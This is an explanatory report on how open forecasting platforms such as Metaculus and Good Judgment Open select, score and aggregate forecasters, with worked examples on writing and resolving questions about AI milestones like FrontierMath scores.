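# Selecting forecasters and combining their forecasts to predict AI milestones on open platforms

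## What open forecasting platforms do and why forecasters are selected

An open forecasting platform is a website where anyone can register and assign probabilities to future events. The operator publishes questions, such as whether a company will release a certain AI model before a certain date. While a question is open, the operator collects forecasts and combines them into a single public forecast, called the aggregate. When the outcome is clear, it scores everyone who took part. The best-known platforms are Metaculus and Good Judgment Open. Some of their forecasts go directly to institutions. Metaculus, for example, supplied the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with monthly forecasts of respiratory disease.

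Each question has resolution criteria, written rules that set what counts as a Yes, which source decides, and by what date. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a question that is too vague, and suggests asking instead for the country's score in a specific report for a specific year. Unlike an opinion poll, such a question has an answer that people can look up.

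### Probability forecasts, the Brier score and calibration

A probability forecast is the forecaster's estimate, from 0% to 100%, of how likely an event is. A forecast of 80% is compatible with either outcome, so scoring has to measure how close the forecast was to what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

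Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a company will release a new model before July. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the company releases it in time and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the event never happens, a forecast of 99% scores 0.98, while a forecast of 60% scores 0.36.

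Some sites report the same measure on a doubled scale. In an example from Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a 70% forecast for an event that happened scores 0.18, because the site adds the squared error on Yes to the squared error on No. The same forecast scores 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, events with a forecast of 70% should happen roughly 70% of the time (Metaculus, *Less Noise, More Truth*). Large crowds tend to be well calibrated. *The knowability of the future* analyzed about one million resolved contracts on four platforms and found their probabilities highly calibrated overall. However, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* adds that some highly consequential areas showed systematic over- or underestimation.

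Good calibration is a fairly weak requirement, however. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports that 62% of the yes/no questions on the forecasting site Hypermind ended in No. Someone who gave every question a 38% chance of Yes would have been perfectly calibrated over the whole set while knowing nothing about any single question. That person's Brier score would have been about 0.24. Hypermind's own forecasts on those questions averaged a better score, 0.11, because the Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones.

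### Why averaging works, and where it stops

If the available evidence on a question supports a probability of 70%, a forecaster who has read an optimistic interview might say 85%, and another who remembers a similar project that was delayed might say 55%. Their average is 70% because their errors are in opposite directions and cancel. Averaging more people's forecasts usually cancels more of the error. If each person typically misses by 20 percentage points, independently of the others, the average of 25 people typically misses by 20/√25 = 4 points.

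Cancelling does nothing for an error that everyone makes in the same direction. Call this shared bias *b*, the typical individual error around it *s*, and the number of forecasters *n*. The expected squared error of the average is then

*b*² + *s*²/*n*.

With a shared bias of 10 percentage points and individual errors of 20 points, one forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.05. Averaging 25 forecasters reduces it to about 0.012, but adding more can't bring it below 0.01 because the shared bias remains. Metaculus likewise says, in its case for the wisdom of crowds, that individual biases balance out "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way".

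Even if forecasters are not independent, the Brier score of their average forecast is never worse than the average of their individual Brier scores. Suppose two people forecast 60% and 90%. If the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.01, a mean of 0.085, while their average forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. If it does not happen, their mean score is 0.585 and the average forecast scores 0.5625. The gain is 0.0225 in both cases, and it grows with the distance between the two forecasts.

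But the guarantee only compares the crowd with its typical member, and the best member may still do better. Metaculus's Community Prediction is a public median of forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. Metaculus reports that it placed in the 99.5th percentile of the ACX prediction tournament in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024, so about one entrant in 200 finished above it in the first year and about one in 43 in the second. If an operator could identify these people beforehand, it might do better to use only their forecasts.

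### The tournament behind the practice

Much of the confidence that accurate forecasters can be identified in advance comes from one research programme, the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored it from 2011 to 2015. The tournament began with five competing teams and ran for four seasons. Its questions covered politics, economics and security around the world. They stayed open for weeks or months, and forecasters could revise their forecasts as news came in.

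The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the contest. According to *Forecasting Tournaments*, an article on the contest, the project used four measures to beat the simple average of the crowd. It trained people to avoid common biases, gave them incentives to think rigorously in teams and in prediction markets, moved the top performers into elite teams of "super forecasters", and tuned the algorithms that merged the forecasts. Because the project used these measures together, we can't tell from its victory alone how much of the gain came from choosing the right people. The elite forecasters also worked with one another, so some of their accuracy may have come from their teammates.

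In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of predicting a person's accuracy in a season, using more than 55,000 of the project's forecasts that came with written reasons. Accuracy in the previous year was the best predictor, ahead of sixty markers of good and bad reasoning that a language model scored in the explanations. So a forecaster's record carries over, at least from one year's geopolitical questions to the next year's.

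The Good Judgment Project gave rise to a company, Good Judgment Inc, and the term "superforecaster", which means a person whom the project, or later the company, picked for top accuracy. The company still recruits superforecasters, and its criteria on Good Judgment Open are "elite accuracy, along with quality comments and collegiality". Metaculus similarly has paid Pro Forecasters, whom it chooses for their track record and clear written reasoning.

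### The platforms at the end of 2026

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter. Its users have made about three million predictions, and it has resolved more than 11,000 questions. Artificial intelligence is one of its main subjects. The fall 2026 Metaculus Cup, with $5,000 in prizes, runs until January 1, 2027.

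Good Judgment Open, the public site of Good Judgment Inc., groups its questions into themed competitions called challenges, several of which run into 2027. In a list of twenty recent challenges, most are about elections, conflict, economic data or sport, and only one title, on vehicle innovation, relates to technology. This suggests that the site's forecasters earn their records mostly on subjects other than technology.

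A third platform now exists only as an archive. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology started it as Foretell, and the University of Maryland continued it as INFER. In February 2024 RAND, the US policy research organisation, joined the software company Cultivate Labs to rebrand it, and that September RAND launched it as the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND, 2024). RAND's archive keeps the accuracy rankings of the initiative's 3,433 forecasters and the history of 298 scored questions. The initiative too had paid "pro forecasters", whom RAND's *Hear from Pro Forecasters* credits with improving the platform's overall accuracy.

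Hypermind, open since 2014, is a borderline case because anyone can take part for free, but participants trade instead of stating probabilities. This makes it a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event occurs. If a contract that pays 100 sells for 67, observers read the price as a probability of 67%. Hypermind uses play money and shares a few thousand euros a year among its best traders. Everyone starts with the same amount of play money and cannot top it up, so those who trade badly lose their influence on the price. The market in effect gives more weight to people with better records, without Hypermind having to choose them.

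Manifold also uses play money, called mana, and lets users create their own markets. It dropped its real-money option in March 2025 (Legal Sports Report, *Manifold Markets Review*). Polymarket and Kalshi are real-money markets and far larger. Polymarket had 586,000 monthly active users in July 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Kalshi's trading volume was about $142 billion in the third quarter, and nearly half of that involved parlays, which are bets that combine several outcomes (Gouker, 2026, *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*).

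Both companies' legal position is unsettled. CBS News reported in *Some states want to regulate prediction markets. Should the feds let them?* that by June 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal agency that oversees prediction markets, had sued nine states to stop them from regulating the companies. By late November the courts had begun to rule against the industry, and Gouker (2026), in *Can Prediction Markets Thread The Needle On State Taxation And Regulation?*, described companies becoming more open to state regulation that they had called unworkable.

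Betting real money does not seem to make forecasts much more accurate. When Servan-Schreiber adjusted the scores of two real-money markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, to match Hypermind's mix of topics, they were 0.155 and 0.151, against Hypermind's 0.119 (lower is better). This is Hypermind's own report, and the three sites asked different questions, so Servan-Schreiber concludes only that their scores are in the same range.

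A prediction market combines traders' opinions into a price, weighted by how much each trader has staked. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open record each person's probability forecasts alongside their past scores. To study selection, an analyst can use these records to recompute the aggregate with some forecasters left out and see whether it would have been better.

### Everyone, weights or only the best

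An operator with forecasters' track records can count everyone equally, give more influence to people with better records (performance weighting), or keep only the people with the best records (a selected crowd). Suppose five people forecast whether an AI system will reach a certain benchmark score this year, and they say 20%, 35%, 40%, 70% and 85%. The two who said 70% and 85% have the best records.

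| Who counts | Aggregate | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five equally | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All five, the best two with triple weight | 62% | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| The best two only | 77.5% | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The more the operator relies on the two forecasters, the more it gains if they are right and loses if they are wrong. The central question is how much to rely on them to get the best forecasts of AI developments.

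Selecting forecasters is useful on a platform that anyone can join. Some people forecast once and never return, and others may enter bad forecasts on purpose. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes how a forecaster could enter bad forecasts through many puppet accounts to raise her own position in a ranking based on relative accuracy.

The formula for averaging suggests that selecting forecasters may help less than it appears to. Suppose 100 ordinary forecasters have typical independent errors of 25 points, ten selected forecasters have typical independent errors of only 10 points, and both groups share a bias of 5 points. The expected squared error of the average forecast is about 0.0031 for the ordinary group and 0.0035 for the selected group. The ordinary group does slightly better because averaging has already removed most of its noise. When a crowd is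 large, selection therefore helps mainly if the selected people have less shared bias than the rest. These numbers are invented, and real errors are never fully independent, but the conclusion holds for a fairly wide range of values.

It is unclear whether good forecasters have less shared bias on AI, because they earned most of their records on other subjects. The ACE questions were geopolitical. On Hypermind, elections and geopolitics make up 70% of the markets and economics another 21%, while science, technology and health together account for 4%. Metaculus has asked much more about AI, but its largest AI questions remain open. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems that can do most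 economically valuable work at least as well as people. They also note that estimates tied to capability thresholds, like those in Metaculus's AGI questions, have fallen from about 50 years away to about five. Some of that change is a reasonable response to news. But if the earlier estimates were too late, most forecasters were wrong in the same direction, and a good record on elections may not have helped anyone avoid the mistake.

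## Writing the questions and running the challenge

A forecaster's record on AI is only as reliable as the questions it is based on. If the wording is unclear, two people with the same view of the future may get very different scores, and an operator who selects by score will partly be selecting people who happened to interpret the questions the way they were resolved. Most of the work of a forecasting challenge therefore comes before forecasting starts.

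### From a milestone to resolution criteria

The AI milestones that people care about most are usually too vague to score. Metaculus's *Question writing and submission guidelines* include the clairvoyance test, which Metaculus credits to Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could tell you definitively whether the event happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails because nobody has settled how to tell one kind of AI goal from another. Metaculus suggests replacing a vague question with several specific ones that each cover part of it.

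The writer then has to define the terms, name a public source that should still exist when the question ends, and add a fallback in case it doesn't. Metaculus also rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. According to its checklist for moderators, the headline should match the criteria exactly, and the writer should decide whether the question is about the truth or about what a particular source will report.

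That last choice can reverse the answer. In 2025 several sites asked whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* resolved Yes for the IMO. Polymarket named two prize competitions for AI systems as its source, and Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists trades in that market at 99.9 cents on the dollar for No. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* required the AI to keep to the human time limits and the result to be reported within a month. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* counted only models published before the contest, and traders put the chance at 5%. Anyone who compares forecasts across sites by headline is likely to mistake such differences in wording for disagreement about AI.

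Tight wording also causes problems, and no wording entirely avoids both technicalities and ambiguity. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that the resolution criteria on prediction markets and Metaculus keep tripping people up. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* writes that Metaculus questions sometimes resolve against the plain answer because of what most people would call a technicality, but that Manifold's looser questions are often too ambiguous.

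### A worked example

Take the milestone "AI matches human mathematicians", and suppose an organiser wanted a question on it in January 2026. One candidate was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, then had 50 research-level problems, two of them public. Each has an answer that a computer can check. The question might have looked like this:

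| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Headline | Will an AI system score at least 80% on FrontierMath Tier 4 before January 1, 2027? |
| Benchmark | The private Tier 4 problems, in the version current on January 15, 2026 |
| Threshold | 80% before rounding; exactly 80% counts as Yes |
| Source | Epoch AI's public results page or, if that is offline, a written statement from Epoch AI |
| Date | The score must be on the page by 23:59 UTC on December 31, 2026 |
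| Test conditions | One submitted answer per problem; the system may run code |
| Ties | If two systems pass 80%, the question still resolves Yes. In a companion question on which company leads, the company that reached the top score first wins |

This is much narrower than the original idea. Mathematicians also write proofs and choose which problems are worth working on, and Tier 4 tests neither. A companion question could be whether an AI will solve a problem from Epoch AI's separate list of unsolved problems. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI marks such a problem as solved by AI only if the solution was primarily AI-generated.

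Even the narrow question would have run into trouble by the summer. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June it released a new version. For Tier 4, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones, so 19 of the original 50 were faulty. If the answer key was wrong for all 19, a system that solved every problem correctly would have scored about 62% on the old version and 100% on the new one, though some of the faults probably didn't affect scores. If the organiser keeps the old version, the target score may be impossible to reach, but switching to the new one would change the question after people have answered it.

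Smaller revisions matter when a score is close to the threshold. The log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records four minor version changes from November 2025 on. After one set of fixes, Epoch AI adjusted scores it had already published. It helps to state when the organiser will read the score.

The other weak point is the test setup, because a company can get a higher score from the same model by giving it more computing time, better tools, or many attempts that it compares before answering. The example avoids this by accepting only Epoch AI's results, but then a strong system that Epoch AI has not tested does not count. Something similar happened with RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. Its score for the end of 2025 came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that two newer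 models might have done better if anyone had evaluated them.

### A dispute about a test setup

The opposite choice, accepting companies' own results, led to an argument on Manifold in 2025. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people in its yearly forecasting survey to predict the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025, and Manifold copied the question. OpenAI then announced a score of 32% from its internal setup. An earlier Manifold market resolved to "above 30%" based on that figure.

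In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025*, the user bens objected that 32% was more than double Epoch AI's own score for the model. In bens's view, companies have strong reasons to report flattering numbers, and a benchmark score is meaningless unless every model takes the test under the same conditions. Bayesian replied that the criteria covered any AI *system*, including any tools and extra computing it uses. On this view, a model may compare its own attempts as long as nobody shows it the right answers. Bayesian was about 95% sure that the figure was genuine, but accepted that Manifold might have to reverse the earlier resolution if AI Digest did not count it.

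I think Bayesian was right about the wording, since the criteria expressly permitted such tools, though bens had a good argument for writing the question differently. The criteria also limited computing cost, which outsiders can hardly check for a company's internal run. The dispute did not matter much, because AI Digest's year-end figure was 40.7%, well above 32%.

The survey's reference figures had the same problem. The starting score of about 24% for OpenAI's o3 model came from OpenAI, while the final figure came from Epoch AI, which had measured o3 at closer to 19%. So anyone who extrapolated from 24% started about five points too high.

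AI Digest's criteria for 2026, which Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* reproduces, address most of this. If Epoch AI releases an updated version of the benchmark of comparable difficulty, that version counts. Scores that come from automatically grading many answers and keeping the best do not count, and the judge can adjust or disqualify a score if the model saw the problems in training. The AI may not cost more than a human who did equally well. To find that budget, the judge adds up the human cost of the cheapest problems, as many as the AI solved, and then adds the highest of those costs once for each unsolved problem. If ten problems would cost a human $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000, and the AI solves four, the budget is $10,000 for the cheapest four plus 6 × $4,000 for the rest, or $34,000. These rules are fair but take a lot of work to apply, and "comparable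 difficulty" is still a matter of opinion, which is presumably why the criteria give the forecaster Eli Lifland the final say.

### Question types and dates

The example above is a binary question, answered Yes or No. Binary questions are easy to understand and score, but they discard information. For example, Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026* resolved No, and it would have done so whether the best score was 20% or 84%.

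Forecasters answer a numeric question with a probability distribution over possible scores, so it separates people who were nearly right from people who were far off. The question writer has to set a range, and Metaculus lets forecasters put probability outside it if the writer leaves the bounds open. Date questions work the same way, with dates in place of scores. They suit milestones that will probably happen eventually, such as the first general AI system.

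Multiple-choice questions suit races between companies, but they need more rules. In Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026), the options are four companies, "a Chinese organization" and "another organization". The question uses the ranking that the Center for AI Safety reports for the test Humanity's Last Exam at about 5 p.m. Eastern Time that day. In a tie, the model that reached the score first wins, and if one company buys another, the successor counts as the company named. Metaculus can also group several binary questions on one page, but it computes each question's aggregate separately, so the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes may not add up to 100%.

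Every question has an opening date, a closing date after which nobody can change a forecast, and a resolution date. For a scheduled event, Metaculus advises closing the question just before the event. A model could pass a benchmark threshold on any day, so a question about a threshold should stay open until shortly before its deadline. If a model passes the threshold in August, Metaculus moves the closing time to August and scores forecasts only up to then. It lets the question writer backdate the closing to before the event only when the timing has no bearing on the answer, as with the success or failure of a rocket launch whose date is unknown. A question about whether something will happen "before January 1" does not qualify, because its answer depends on the timing.

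### When to show the crowd's forecast

Forecasters who can see the aggregate can update faster. Someone who missed a model release will notice that the aggregate has moved and look for the reason. A forecaster who says 5% when everyone else says 90% may discover that they misread the criteria. But some people will copy the aggregate, and their forecasts will add little information.

A simple calculation shows how much this can cost. Take 25 forecasters with independent errors of 20 points, whose average typically misses by 4 points. Now show everyone the first person's forecast, and suppose each of the other 24 reports the midpoint between it and their own estimate. The first person's error now has a weight of 0.52 in the average, and each of the others has a weight of 0.02. The typical error of the average is

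20 × √(0.52² + 24 × 0.02²) ≈ 10.6 points.

This overstates the damage on a real platform, where the displayed median changes as people join. But the earliest forecasts are the riskiest to display, so Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens. After that, users can choose to keep it hidden.

Hiding the aggregate for longer would keep forecasts more independent, but forecasters would respond more slowly to news and misreadings would last longer. Readers would also have to wait longer for a forecast. I expect the loss to be largest on technical questions, where perhaps three people follow the benchmark closely and the others could learn from them. But an operator who wants to select forecasters has an extra reason to hide the aggregate, since forecasters without any skill can build a good record by copying a good crowd.

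### Recruiting forecasters

AI Digest's 2025 survey had eleven questions. According to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, five were about benchmarks, four about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models, one about AI companies' revenue and one about public concern. People answered around the start of the year, and the organisers compared the answers with the situation at the end of the year. Anyone could take part, but AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its newsletter, and the survey mostly reached people with a particular view of AI. According to Epoch AI, 73% of the 421 participants said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though mostly of five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

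The reward was a place on a public leaderboard. Lifland, who decided the resolutions and chose the scoring method, also took part but stayed anonymous on the leaderboard, as he explains in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The 2026 edition accepted forecasts until January 25, and participants could skip any question.

The yearly contest that Metaculus runs with the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX) is much larger, but only partly about AI. The 2025 edition had 33 questions on politics, international affairs, AI and other subjects, with $10,000 in prizes. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* reports that more than 4,500 people entered. For 2026, readers suggested all the questions, and the prize pool was again $10,000. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, only forecasts standing on January 17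 count for the prizes, although people can keep updating all year. This lets people who have no time to follow the news compete on equal terms, but it gives no credit for responding well to later events.

Some challenges last much longer. Metaculus' *Tournaments* page lists an AI Pathways Tournament with 20 questions and a $5,000 prize pool that closes in January 2031. Metaculus also runs a $50,000 tournament for Metaculus bots three times a year, each with 300 to 500 questions. Prizes attract participants, but some prize rules give them a reason to exaggerate their forecasts.

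### Resolving and annulling

On Metaculus, only staff can resolve questions. For the most important ones, Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council, a person or group named in the criteria. It tries not to change a question once people have forecast on it, because a clarification that favors one interpretation hurts everyone who relied on another.

Since April 2023, Metaculus has distinguished two kinds of questions that have no fair answer. It resolves a question as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, for example because reports conflict. It annuls a question if the facts are clear but the wording doesn't fit them, or if an assumption behind the question has failed. Nobody receives a score in either case.

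AI questions often have to be annulled or left unresolved. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion from medium to high in 2025, but OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April, so the organisers could not resolve the question. Metaculus annulled the question on FrontierMath Tier 4 in its group *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, which had 143 forecasters and a deadline of September 2026, probably because Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark in June.

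Annulling questions is fair to forecasters, but it probably biases the record. The questions most likely to be annulled are those where something changed that the question writer had not expected, and these may best show who can foresee change.

### Why AI questions are harder than most

Benchmarks have a maximum score, and AI systems now approach it quickly. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so scores no longer separate good systems from better ones. In July 2026 the Metaculus forecast for the top score before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, was 96.5%, with a range of 94.4% to 98.3%. With so little room left, a good forecaster can hardly do better than a mediocre one who knows the current score.

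A long-range question can become outdated even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert in its survey expected the best score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro to reach 33% by the end of 2030, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. News can also arrive while people are still answering. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that began on April 20, 2026 with a question on how long a software task AI can complete. On May 8, the evaluation group METR added a new Anthropic model to the benchmark behind the question. People who answered in May could have known more than people who answered in April, so a comparison of their accuracy would have to account for when they answered.

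Questions about quantities without a ceiling, such as revenue or the length of tasks, stay useful for longer, but their starting figures can be out of date. For its 2025 question on AI companies' combined annualized revenue, AI Digest gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion.

Many AI questions also depend on the same thing. A better model usually raises scores in mathematics, programming and computer use together, and Epoch AI found the survey's five benchmarks to be quite correlated. A person who expects fast progress will tend to be right or wrong on all of them at once. If a forecaster's scores on any two questions have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions contain about as much information on that person's skill as

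*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, which is my own guess for illustration, 20 questions are worth about three. Adding more of the same kind hardly helps, since even 200 would be worth only 3.3. An organiser gains more from adding questions on regulation, chip exports or public opinion, or from running the challenge again the next year.

But repeating a challenge takes time, and few AI questions resolve in any one year. AI Digest's 2025 survey produced ten usable outcomes. Some questions in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), usually those with horizons of more than two years, would resolve only after Metaculus had judged the tournament and paid the prizes. Such questions may be the most useful for policy, but organizers can't use them to measure a forecaster's skill until years later.

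Finally, technical questions attract few forecasters. In June 2026, the Metaculus question on when the first general AI system will arrive had about 1,900 forecasters. A question on whether the two largest AI labs will together earn more than $1 trillion a year by 2030 had nine, and several questions on Chinese-made AI chips had between 50 and 60. Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025), on Humanity's Last Exam, had 14 forecasters. Good Judgment Open has the same problem. Its question on the 2025 ARC Prize, an AI competition, drew 23 forecasters, compared with an average of 136 for its questions in their first six months, according to Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025).

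Selecting the best forecasters is harder when few people answer a question. The best tenth of 1,900 people is 190, but the best tenth of 23 is only two, too few for their individual errors to cancel much. An operator who wants a selected crowd on a technical question may have to recruit or pay skilled forecasters to answer it.

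## Scoring forecasters and telling skill from luck

To find skilled forecasters, an operator has to score each person's record. Several scoring methods are in use, and they rank people differently. Luck affects all of the scores a lot, usually more than a single contest can average out.

### The logarithmic score

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score equal to the probability that the forecaster put on the actual outcome. Someone forecasting whether a fair die will land on six would average 0.72 with the honest answer of 17%, but 0.80 with 5%. The Brier score, where lower is better, is proper. If you believe an event has an 80% chance, you expect a Brier score of 0.16 if you say 80% and 0.17 if you say 70% or 90%.

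The logarithmic score, or log score, is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0, and all others score below 0. A forecast of 80% scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not.

The log score penalizes extreme mistakes much more than the Brier score does. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecast of 0% would score minus infinity, so Metaculus only accepts forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

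The Brier and log scores can rank forecasters differently. If the true chance of an event is 5%, a forecast of 1% gets a better Brier score on average than a forecast of 10%, but a worse log score. Metaculus chose the log score because it wants good forecasts of rare, consequential events.

### Peer scores, totals and averages

A log score of −0.5 is good on a hard question and poor on an easy one. Metaculus therefore also compares each person with the others who answered the same question. The peer score is

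100 × (own log score − average log score of the other forecasters).

Suppose three people forecast 60%, 80% and 90%. If the event happens, their peer scores are −34.7, +8.5 and +26.2. If it does not, the scores are +104, 0 and −104. The scores on a question always add up to zero. The Community Prediction's peer score averages 14.8, according to Metaculus, and it has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016.

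Peer scores adjust for how hard the question is but not for how skilled the other forecasters are. An average of +15 against a dozen AI chip specialists is probably a greater achievement than +15 against a thousand casual users.

Forecasters' incentives also depend on whether the operator adds up their scores or averages them. One Metaculus ranking adds up Baseline scores, which are log scores rescaled so that a 50% forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100. Most people score above 0 on average, so this ranking rewards them for forecasting on more questions. Averaging instead rewards people for avoiding hard questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* proves that someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question whose probability is between 20% and 80%, even if they know the probability exactly, because their expected score on it would be worse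 than their average.

Rewarding volume also encourages copying. One of the paper's two authors, then a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, estimated that under the points system of the time, a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the community median on every question.

### Scoring over time or at one moment

Most platforms average a person's score over the life of the question. In an example from Metaculus, a question is open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, says 40% on the second and 70% on the third, stays at 70% on the fourth, and says 80% on the fifth. The daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27. Anyone who expects to score above zero gains by starting early, and everyone gains by updating when news comes in.

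A spot score uses only the forecast in place at one moment, usually when the platform reveals the crowd's forecast, so forecasters can't improve it by copying the crowd. An operator who needs forecasts that keep up with the news should select forecasters by their time-averaged scores. For one-off estimates of AI milestones, spot scores seem better, because a time-averaged score partly measures how often someone logs in.

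Averaging scores over time can reward exaggerated forecasts when a question can resolve early. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves No after a year. In 2021, Good Judgment Open averaged the score over the time until the question resolved. The first two weeks therefore made up the whole score if the event happened but only 2/52 of it if it did not, so exaggerating the probability during those weeks carried little penalty. *Alignment Problems* calculates that the best opening forecast for someone who believed the chance was 10% was 74%. Metaculus avoids this by always dividing by the question's planned length and scoring the time after an early resolution as zero.

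Many AI questions have this form, since a lab can pass a threshold on any day but the question can't resolve No until the deadline. This also distorts forecasters' track records. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* gives the example of ten five-year questions, each with a 50% chance of resolving Yes this week and otherwise resolving No at the end. A forecaster who said 99% on all ten will have about five successes and no failures next week, because the failures will take five years to appear. An operator who selects AI forecasters based on the questions that have resolved so far will therefore tend to select people who expect fast progress, whether or not they are right. Metaculus deals with this by assigning each question to a scoring period according to its scheduled closing date.

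### Scoring numeric forecasts

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) turns a forecaster's probability distribution on a numeric question into a set of yes/no forecasts, one for every possible threshold, and averages their Brier scores. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that the result is at most *x*, and the range runs from 0 to 1, then

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[outcome ≤ *x*])² d*x*,

where the bracketed term is 1 for thresholds at or above the outcome and 0 for those below it. Lower is better. If someone spreads their probability evenly between 40% and 60%, the CRPS is 0.017 if the result is 50%, 0.077 if it is 61% and 0.367 if it is 90%.

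The log score for numeric questions uses only the height of the distribution at the actual result. The forecaster above put no probability on 61% or 90%, so they would score equally badly with either result. Metaculus surveyed its users on the two approaches, found them split, and kept the log score.

The CRPS is probably better than the log score for selecting forecasters from a short record. A Metaculus researcher wrote that scores like the log score have more appealing theoretical properties but likely add noise in practice. The CRPS is also bounded, so one overconfident forecast can't outweigh many good ones.

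### How many questions it takes

Suppose every event on a list has a true chance of 80%. Ann always says 80% and Ben always says 70%. When an event happens, Ann's Brier score is 0.04 and Ben's is 0.09, so Ann gains 0.05. When it does not, Ann scores 0.64 and Ben 0.49, so Ann loses 0.15. Ann's average advantage is

0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.01.

The two possible results are 0.20 apart, so the standard deviation per question is 0.20 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.08, eight times the advantage. Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.08/√*n*. The usual threshold for calling a difference real is two standard errors. The advantage reaches that threshold when √*n* = 16, which takes 256 questions.

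Ann leads only if more than three quarters of the events happen. The chance of this is 68% after ten questions and 87% after 100.

If one forecaster knows the true probability *p* and another is off by *d*, the expected gap between their scores reaches two standard errors after 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² questions.

| True chance | Weaker forecaster's error | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
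| 80% | 5 points | 1,024 |
| 80% | 10 points | 256 |
| 80% | 20 points | 64 |
| 80% | 30 points | 28 |
| 50% | 10 points | 400 |

A few dozen independent questions are enough to identify forecasters who are badly wrong, but not to rank the good ones. An operator with a short record can therefore drop the worst forecasters more reliably than it can pick the best.

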